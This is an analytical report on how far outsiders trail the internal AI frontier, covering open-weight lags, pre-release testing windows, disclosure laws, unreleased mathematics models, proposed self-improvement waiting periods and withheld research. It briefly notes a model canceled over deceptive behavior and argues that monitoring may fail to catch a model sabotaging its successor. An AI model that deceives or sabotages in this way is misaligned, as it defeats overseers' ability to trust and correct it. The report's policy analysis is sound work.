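The main drawback of open-weight models for capability research is that they trail closed ones, currently by about four to seven months. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. At the faster published rate, the time horizon doubles once in four months. The 8-point gap suggests a larger difference in time horizon, roughly a factor of three, if five points still correspond to one doubling.

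The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a gap of six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI institute had estimated four to seven months for the same ability. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the gap was about seven months. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so if the rise was steady, a seven-month gap corresponds to about 36 percentage points.

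*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open models took to match particular closed ones. Open models needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, but only 4.8 and 6 months to match two leading models from late 2025. The gap in practical work is probably wider than the benchmarks suggest, since the publisher's own staff prefer Fable 5 for daily work to Kimi K3, an open model that may score higher on the article's chosen benchmarks. The article attributes this preference partly to the better products built around Fable and partly to how easily developers can tune a model to public tests.

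All these estimates compare open models with closed models already on sale. A researcher who needs to see inside a model is behind the internal frontier by the gap they measure plus the release lag.

### Access before release

Outside evaluators sometimes get a model before the public does, but usually with less control over it than anyone has over an open-weight model. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three kinds. With black-box access, evaluators can send questions and read the answers, and sometimes the reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model on their own data. White-box access gives them all the model's internal calculations.

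The level of access affects how precisely evaluators can measure a capability. To estimate how likely a model is to give a certain answer, an evaluator with black-box access has to ask many times and count, while one with grey-box access can often calculate the probability directly. Training the model further can also reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. However, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access makes a model easier to steal or reverse-engineer, though they think companies can manage the risk. For now, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of outside evaluations.

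The time for testing is often short as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research, and miclchen checked only some of it, so the figures may contain errors.

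| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
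| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

All of these periods are shorter than 20 business days. Before the release of Opus 4.6, the evaluator Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. The dated cases don't show whether testing time has declined in general. Testing times were already under a week in 2024, different evaluators run different tests, and METR later had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. Companies also don't disclose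 every arrangement, and the undisclosed ones could be better or worse.

Short tests are more likely to miss a capability than to falsely indicate one. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less can look for obvious weaknesses using existing tools, but usually lack time to design new tests, build suitable software around the model or rerun tests that failed. The evaluators' published results may therefore understate what the model can do. The company may also change the model before release, in which case the results describe a version that was never released.

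Evaluators have little power to demand better conditions. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator that wants access again has some reason to avoid embarrassing the company, although the interview does not show that any evaluator has softened its findings.

Employees have the most access. They can compare successive versions of a model during training, try it without the public safety filters if their role allows, and use it for months on real work. They also know which experiments failed, but confidentiality limits what they can tell others. The METR team with employee-like access at Anthropic is a rare case of outsiders working under similar conditions.

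### What companies disclose

Outsiders who cannot examine a model have to rely on what its developer discloses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, scores companies' disclosures out of 100. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, each with a written standard for adequate disclosure. The indicators cover the data, labor and computing power used to build a company's flagship model, the model itself, and its distribution and effects. Companies could submit their own reports and respond to the team's findings. The team gathered the information itself for six companies that did not submit a report, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

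Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives average company scores of 37 for 2023, 58 for 2024 and 40 for 2025. The average fell in 2025 partly because the team added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points.

But some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Among companies scored in both years, Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral by 37 points and OpenAI by 14, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon each lost six points or fewer. IBM scored 95 under the same stricter rules, so a high score was still possible. The average is therefore weak evidence of how much openness has declined, but it is good evidence that most large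 developers disclose much less than they could.

For capability research, the details of the index matter more than the total score. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results for their flagship models but often leave out what an outsider would need to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A high score also reveals little about the most advanced work inside a company, since the index concerns flagship models.

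### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents.

Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law exempts both kinds of report from public records requests, so officials may learn something about the internal frontier that university researchers and the public cannot.

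New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The frameworks will be useful to researchers who study company policy, but they describe how a company intends to handle a capability and need not include measurements of it.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which outsiders cannot determine by querying an API. How much researchers learn will depend on what the auditors and companies make public. University groups will still need a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

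## Models and results kept inside companies

A release lag usually becomes public only after the release, when a company, a journalist or an employee discloses the earlier date. Enough of these dates have come out since 2022 to compile a short list of lags, but the lags are only roughly comparable because the dates do not all mark the same event.

### Cases with known dates

OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. ChatGPT came out between those dates, running on an older model, so academics who tested it early were studying a system that OpenAI had already surpassed. Buck and Anders write that they would have liked to know at the time that GPT-4 was qualitatively more intelligent than one might have expected.

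The lag for o1 is harder to determine. Buck and Anders measure it from November 2023, when the press learned of an internal OpenAI project called Q*, to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. But Q* may have been much weaker than the released model, in which case OpenAI spent some of those ten months on ordinary development.

Even a company's own account can leave the dates vague. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained its Sonnet model 9 to 12 months earlier. By then Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and Amodei did not say which one he meant. The lag between training and release was two to five months if he meant the first version and six to nine if he meant the second.

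OpenAI had still not released its gold-medal model from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad on August 28, when AI Frontiers discussed it. Google DeepMind, which also announced a gold-medal score that July, gave paying subscribers a faster version of its winning model in early August. That version reached only bronze level on the same problems in the company's own tests.

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Claude Mythos on February 24, 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic published test results about a month later, but in late June only selected partners had access to the model. Researchers without access could learn roughly what Mythos could do from the results that spring, but they couldn't try it themselves.

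### Results from models nobody else can use

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra, which it described as better than Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Five days later, the company announced that an internal model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem, open for about 90 years, is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. The model proved that they can, by showing that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

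The model had been in training only since late August and was significantly better at mathematics than Astra, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Astra was therefore already behind OpenAI's best internal model on the day it went on sale. OpenAI's own staff did not know how strong the new model was. They had it try all six unsolved Millennium problems, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The effort used up to 10,000 AI agents at once, ran for 88 hours and cost millions of dollars in computing.

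Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems and made a breakthrough on August 15. By September 1 OpenAI had heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which prompted it to launch its agents. Buckmaster then hurriedly published the pair's results. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before it came out, and it acknowledges their priority on a related set of equations. News of an unpublished result had reached a competitor in about two weeks, and competition ended the delay in publishing it.

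On October 6 OpenAI released a much larger set of results from an internal frontier model, which it had given about 4,000 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI had sorted into 372 groups. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, which by one AI-compiled ranking included 90 of the 500 most important in the field, so 6% is a better result here than it would be on most benchmarks.

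The model also needed far less computing power than the Navier–Stokes effort. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost of that at $100 to $1,000.

Companies that publish such results reveal a capability without giving access to it. Mathematics suits this kind of disclosure unusually well because anyone can check a proof without trusting the company or using the model. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October results, and the release's public history recorded three withdrawals and 14 repairs within days. If OpenAI had announced that an internal model diagnosed patients better than doctors, outsiders would have had nothing comparable to check.

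Even a perfect proof leaves out much of what a capability researcher wants to know. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Nobody outside the company can give the model 200 problems of their own choosing, change the wording, or find out whether it is good at law. OpenAI did at least say how many problems it had tried. Without that number, readers could not have told a model that solves 6% of hard problems from one that solves 60%.

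Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis came out in two stages. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and says that a certain infinite set of points all lie on one line. *OpenAI 宣布用 AI 模型 88 小时攻克了千禧年大奖难题* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reported that Anthropic announced in August 2026 that an unreleased Claude research model had proved that at least 67.2% of the points do, up from the previous record of 41.6%. On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) describes the model as an unreleased "research" version of Claude. Anyone who took the August announcement seriously had three months' warning that a larger result might follow, but could not test how close it was.

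Some finished models are never released. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report relayed in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had been released by November 21, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

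### What the dated cases add up to

| Model | Inside the company | First public word | Public release | Release lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | 7 months | Buck and Anders |
| o1 | By November 2023, as Q* | November 2023, as a rumor | September 2024 | At least 10 months, counting from Q* | Buck and Anders |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | Unreleased on August 28, 2025 | Over 1 month | AI Frontiers |
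| Claude Mythos, first version | February 24, 2026 | About a month later | Unreleased in late June 2026 | At least 4 months | *Beware delaying public deployment* |
| Claude research model | By August 2026 | August 2026 | Unreleased on November 24, 2026 | About 3 months or more, if the August and November models are the same | 杨; Mills |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Late August 2026 | September 8, 2026 | Unreleased on November 24, 2026 | About 3 months or more | The Pioneer; Mills |
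| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | September 2026 | Canceled | None | Moon |

OpenAI took seven months to disclose GPT-4 and about two weeks to disclose its mathematics model. Companies appear to be revealing their models much sooner, though access to them has not obviously become quicker.

The trend in disclosure may not be real, however, because the table includes only cases that have become public. If a company's staff began using a model in March 2026 and the company first mentions it in March 2027, the disclosure lag will be a year, but the model cannot be in the table yet. For recent models, the table can therefore show only short disclosure lags. The release lags have a similar problem, because four of the waits for release had not ended by the last date in the table and one never will.

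The known cases are also a biased sample, because companies announce results that bring them credit, such as a famous proof, and journalists look for scandals. Neither has much reason to publicize an internal model that is moderately better than the public one at accounting. Gaps of seven months have happened, but these cases can't be used to calculate a typical gap.

Cryptography gives some idea of how long a secret of this kind can last. By 1974, IBM researchers working on a US encryption standard knew about differential cryptanalysis, but they kept quiet at the request of the National Security Agency. The technique attacks a cipher by tracking how small changes in the message alter the encrypted text. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, and in 1994 IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed that the company had already known about it. In 1973, Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, the British signals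 intelligence agency, worked out a form of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics announced essentially the same method in 1977, but GCHQ did not disclose its own work until 1997. Outsiders needed about 16 years to find the first idea and four to find the second, and they learned only years later that someone had been ahead of them. AI companies would struggle to keep secrets this long because they lack an intelligence agency's legal powers, their staff change employers, and several competitors are working toward the same capabilities. A rival will probably match a hidden capability within months or a few years, but the fact that another company had it first could stay secret for much longer.

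### How much an insider knows

Buck and Anders reached their 2.5-month estimate through a thought experiment. Buck imagined choosing between a job at a frontier company and a crystal ball that reveals everything Buck would otherwise learn over the next few months, and asked how many months ahead the ball would have to see to be as useful as the job in making AI go well. Buck's answer is a personal judgment rather than a measurement, although it was similar to the median view of the company staff Buck asked.

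The outsider in this comparison, Buck, is unusually well informed, since he talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time and hears rumors and the occasional leak. A medical researcher who relies on journals would presumably gain much more than 2.5 months from the same job. Companies also keep some projects from their own staff, and employees, like Buck, mostly have only rumors about other companies. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between an outsider like Buck and the chief executive.

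Buck and Anders rank safety practices and the trustworthiness of managers first among the things an insider learns, the abilities of new models second and training methods last. But they give examples of important technical secrets. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data. OpenAI was also secretive at first about how it trained models to reason step by step, though Buck and Anders have heard that it wrongly assumed its competitors already knew.

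The estimate excludes the advantage a company gets from using its newest model for its own research, which may now be considerable. It is also somewhat out of date, because when Buck and Anders wrote, Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos and neither company had shown what its mathematics models could do.

The more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills in November described a wider gap, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous and gave no measurements, so it is unclear what "far more powerful" means. The proofs confirm that a gap exists in mathematics, but most other fields have no comparable public evidence.

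The two accounts can be reconciled because a short lead in time can still be a large lead in capability. OpenAI called its internal model's improvement a "step change", and the start of Astra's release and the Navier–Stokes proof were only days apart. An insider might be only a few weeks ahead of the public and still have seen something the public would not have predicted.

### Whether the gap will grow

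In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the leading company to release less and less of what it has. He points out that selling a model takes work that using it internally does not. The company has to build filters against misuse, design an interface, make arrangements with cloud providers and train the model in skills that don't help with AI research, such as slide design. This work slows down recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Patel thinks a company will earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by getting a little more use out of its current models. If each release also threatens another group of workers, the company may prefer to avoid the public reaction by keeping its models internal.

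A lag of the same length would hide more capability growth if progress sped up. A three-month lag hides a 1.7-fold increase when capability doubles every four months, but an eightfold increase when it doubles every month.

Some internal systems are not meant for sale. AI Frontiers gives the example of "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and kept for its own engineers. Such a system may never be released, so counting the months until its release makes no sense.

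*Beware delaying public deployment* adds safety policy as a less obvious cause. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model delays public access while staff keep using it. The essay's examples include Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, the US restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, and pre-release legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its author worries that by the time an unsafe model reaches the public, the company may already have used it to build something more dangerous.

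Buck and Anders argue, by contrast, that competition forces companies to release models early. The pace of releases partly supports this. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two smaller models on September 22 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. But frequent releases can still leave a large gap between internal and public models. If a company releases a new model every six weeks and each is already four months old, the company is always at least four months ahead of its customers.

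Buck and Anders expect the competitive pressure to ease if one company pulls far ahead, so they disagree with Patel largely about how close the race will stay. What happened in autumn 2026 fits poorly with the argument that competition speeds up release. Anthropic and OpenAI looked closely matched, with each using an unreleased model to solve a Millennium problem within eleven weeks of the other, yet neither released its model promptly. Competition may still get these models out sooner than GPT-4, since the wait so far is three months, compared with seven for GPT-4, and OpenAI says it is working to release its model responsibly.

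### Proposed waiting periods

A government could try to directly regulate companies' use of hidden models to build better ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day version on its own models.

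Patel supports the waiting period but would require the company to release the model first. No company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. In a footnote, *Beware delaying public deployment* had already suggested something similar for models close to automating AI research.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on January 1, 2027, and needs until February 1 to make it safe to sell. Under Anthropic's experiment, staff could use the model for capability research from January 15. Amodei's legislation would make them wait until sometime between March 2 and April 1. Neither would require the company to release the model. Under Patel's rule, research could begin on May 2, and each week the company delayed release past February 1 would delay research by a week. The rule would reverse the leading company's incentive to keep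 its models internal, but it would also give the company a reason to rush its safety work. A model that the company never used for capability research, such as one that only proved theorems, could still stay secret indefinitely.

Some critics think the waits are too short to matter. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland calls this helpful but wants a longer period. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both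 estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they are not independent, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is blunter about Anthropic's offer, writing that its inadequacy "very nearly makes me speechless." Häggström supposes that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

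One objection to requiring public release is that people could use the model to make biological weapons or break into computer systems. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. The author is less sure that this would hold over a few years, because public access also helps defenders prepare. The essay suggests that the biggest drawback of release may be that rivals could use the model for their own research or for distillation. Patel would let companies address this objection by making public models refuse to do frontier AI research.

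On misuse, Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to build its successor. If a company's monitoring cannot catch the model helping someone make a weapon, it cannot be relied on to catch the model sabotaging its successor. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills something similar: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This argument is persuasive for a model that might misbehave on its own initiative, but weaker for an obedient model that is dangerous only when a malicious person instructs it, since a company can choose its employees but not its millions of customers. How much Patel's rule would help therefore depends on which danger is greater, and people outside the companies cannot yet test the models to find out.

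## Research papers held back

A company can sell a model while withholding much of the research behind it. That research includes methods, such as a cheaper way to train a model, and findings, such as a poor result on a test. Outsiders tend to underestimate what a company's next models will do when it hides its methods, and to overestimate the models it already sells when it hides unflattering findings. The evidence that companies withhold both comes mostly from people who have worked for them.

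### Google DeepMind's rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, according to Fortune (2026). The time horizon of the best models grows 1.8-fold in six months by the slower published estimate and 2.8-fold by the faster one.

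DeepMind blocked other papers altogether, including some that contained sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, or compared Gemini unfavorably with its competitors, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Blocking unfavorable comparisons can distort the literature even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose DeepMind's researchers run 20 fair comparisons between Gemini and a rival model, and Gemini wins 10. If the company publishes all 10 wins but blocks 6 of the 10 losses, Gemini appears to win 10 of 14 comparisons, or 71%, even though it is only as good as its rival.

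DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, so a wish to flatter Gemini doesn't explain everything the scientists described. ITdaily reports that DeepMind didn't want to appear "hostile". Blocking papers critical of either company's models makes leading models in general look more reliable than they are, and university groups then have to rediscover the flaws.

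DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Because the company acknowledged the change, the testimony is good evidence that the rules became stricter. But seven people's accounts cannot establish how many papers the rules stopped, and scientists whose papers were blocked are more likely to talk to a journalist than those whose papers were approved.

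Other scientists may have kept quiet for legal reasons. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that many of DeepMind's London staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The agreement covers public criticism rather than papers, and Google may not be able to enforce it. But one employee thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people", and someone who fears a lawsuit is unlikely to tell a newspaper about a blocked paper.

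One scientist told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing is "a career killer for a researcher", and the restrictions were a direct reason some researchers left. Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI researchers work, told Fortune that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. By its count, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. But a second Fortune article (2026) attributes the laboratory's troubles to stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout, which could also make people leave. Staff at Meta and OpenAI have made similar complaints about publishing, so probably not everyone who moved there wanted more freedom to publish.

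Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules marked "the end of an era". Abildgaard doubted that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold so readily. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and more than two million researchers have used its second version. This worry goes further than the evidence, because the reported embargo covered generative AI, where Google competes directly with OpenAI, and not biology.

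### OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

In December 2025 WIRED reported a related complaint about OpenAI's economic research. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) reports that four sources claimed the company had become hesitant to publish work on the negative effects of AI, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left that September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) describes his farewell message, in which he wrote of a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member also left. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left in October 2024, he had also complained that it had become hard to publish on some important topics.

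OpenAI denies suppressing research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and has to take responsibility for outcomes. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024, but a larger team can still publish selectively. eWeek does not identify any study that OpenAI suppressed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company had a good reason to hold one back.

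If the complaint is correct, withholding the research would make the company's models look less capable than they are, because evidence that a model can replace workers is also evidence that it is capable. DeepMind's blocked comparisons would have the opposite effect on outsiders' beliefs.

In the autumn of 2025, Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that work from Meta's Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Research laboratory (FAIR) would have to go through an additional review before publication. According to heise online's *FAIR*, Meta wanted the researchers to spend more time on products and less on publishing, partly because other companies could benefit from the papers. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", which does not rule out longer waits before publication.

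Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI researcher, considered stepping down that September, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. Part of the reason, according to the article, was that Meta had chosen someone else as chief scientist of its superintelligence group, so the publication rules may not have been the main reason. In a May 2024 post quoted in Houssard's *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), LeCun argued that research does not count as science until it is published in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

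The reports about Anthropic concern what outsiders can publish about its models. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar commitment days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory would take its secrets to another.

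Some of the proposed safeguards would protect secrets without restricting what evaluators write, such as having company employees watch the evaluators work or barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But readers may need information that a company considers secret to judge a model's risks, and another person told Reuters that this had led to arguments and redactions. In response to the report, Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

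eWeek contrasts OpenAI's caution about job losses with Amodei's repeated warnings that AI could automate much white-collar work. Those warnings show that Anthropic's leader will discuss the subject in public. They are weak evidence about how the company treats its own researchers' papers.

### Counting company papers

If companies were holding back a large share of their research, fewer of their papers might appear at the conferences where AI researchers publish much of their work. Three studies have looked for such a change. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted papers according to where their authors worked. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked at who funded the work. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) counted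 papers that companies and universities wrote together.

| Study | Papers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | 56,800 from five conferences, 2014–2024 | At least one author works for a company | Share peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | About 49,800 from ten conferences, 1998–2022 | The acknowledgments name a company as a funder | Share rose to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022 |
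| Yamauchi and Katsurai | 20,549 from two conferences, 2010–2023 | At least one author from a company and one from academia | Share peaked in 2020–2021, then fell |

All three studies found a peak around 2020. They are not fully independent, because the two conferences in the smallest study are also in the other two. But their methods differ, so a mistake in classifying papers is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Coakley and colleagues ran each paper through a language model to determine whether any author worked for a company. When they checked 160 papers by hand, they found that the model had classified 96% of them correctly.

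Gnewuch and Ruas report a 14% relative decline in the share of company-funded papers. The share itself fell by only about two percentage points, from 11% to 9%. (These rounded shares would imply a relative decline of 18%, so the actual drop must be slightly under two points.) Acknowledgments are also an imperfect guide to a company's own research, since employees have little reason to thank their employer for funding them. The ten conferences do not include NeurIPS, the largest of the five that Coakley and colleagues studied.

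As the share of company-funded papers fell, other researchers cited them more. By 2021, AI papers were citing company-funded work disproportionately often relative to its share of the literature. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Some of these citations are to tools that companies give away, such as Meta's PyTorch, so they reflect the usefulness of the tools as much as the quality of the research.

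The study's more striking comparison is less reliable because the citation threshold was lower for company-funded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. Company-funded papers have an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them have at least 570 citations each. The much larger group with other funding has an h-index of 893, so a paper in that group needed at least 893 citations to count.

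The company papers that do appear at conferences have become better documented. Coakley and colleagues checked each paper for seven items, including code, data and the hardware used. From 2014 to 2017 academic papers tended to do better, but since 2018 papers with a company author have more often done better. Over the whole period the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Companies' lead also does not extend to sharing code, the most valuable item for anyone repeating the work. In 2024, academic papers still shared code more often at most of the five conferences, while company papers more often explained how they had divided their data between training and testing. A small replication study that Coakley and colleagues cite reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of 15 that shared data alone.

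Companies may have become more secretive even though the papers they publish are better documented. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic research, whose code no longer gives the company an advantage. If companies withhold the papers closest to their products, the average published paper will become more open even as the companies disclose less.

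Houssard tested whether companies and universities have grown more alike by comparing how academic, company and mixed teams handled their papers and code in four areas of AI, and found that academic and company practices still differed greatly. Only the mixed teams leaned toward companies' habits, and their papers and code were also more successful. A company that focuses on code may disclose useful work without writing a paper, and a count of papers would miss that work.

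### Other reasons for the decline

Companies' share of papers can fall even while they publish more of them. Coakley and colleagues at one point describe the number of industry papers as having declined, but their chart shows percentages. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of company papers would have fallen only if the companies' share had dropped by more than about 45%. If their share had dropped from 30% to 20%, for example, they would have gone from about 1,985 papers to 2,405. Growth in academic research can lower the companies' share with no change in company policy.

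Companies have also moved results elsewhere. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that Meta put its report on the first Llama model on a preprint server and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. None of the three counts would include these reports, the system cards and blog posts in which companies now describe much of their work, or OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts from October 2026. Gnewuch and Ruas also suggest that the pandemic made preprints more popular and that companies may have cut their spending on conferences.

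Staff moves can change the counts too. If a researcher leaves a company that submits papers to conferences for one that prefers to publish on its own website, the industry total falls even though neither company has changed its rules. Cunningham went from OpenAI to the nonprofit METR, according to Gizmodo, so a paper that OpenAI might once have published could now come from outside industry. Coakley and colleagues count papers by mixed teams as industry work, so a decline in collaboration would lower the industry share even if companies published just as much on their own.

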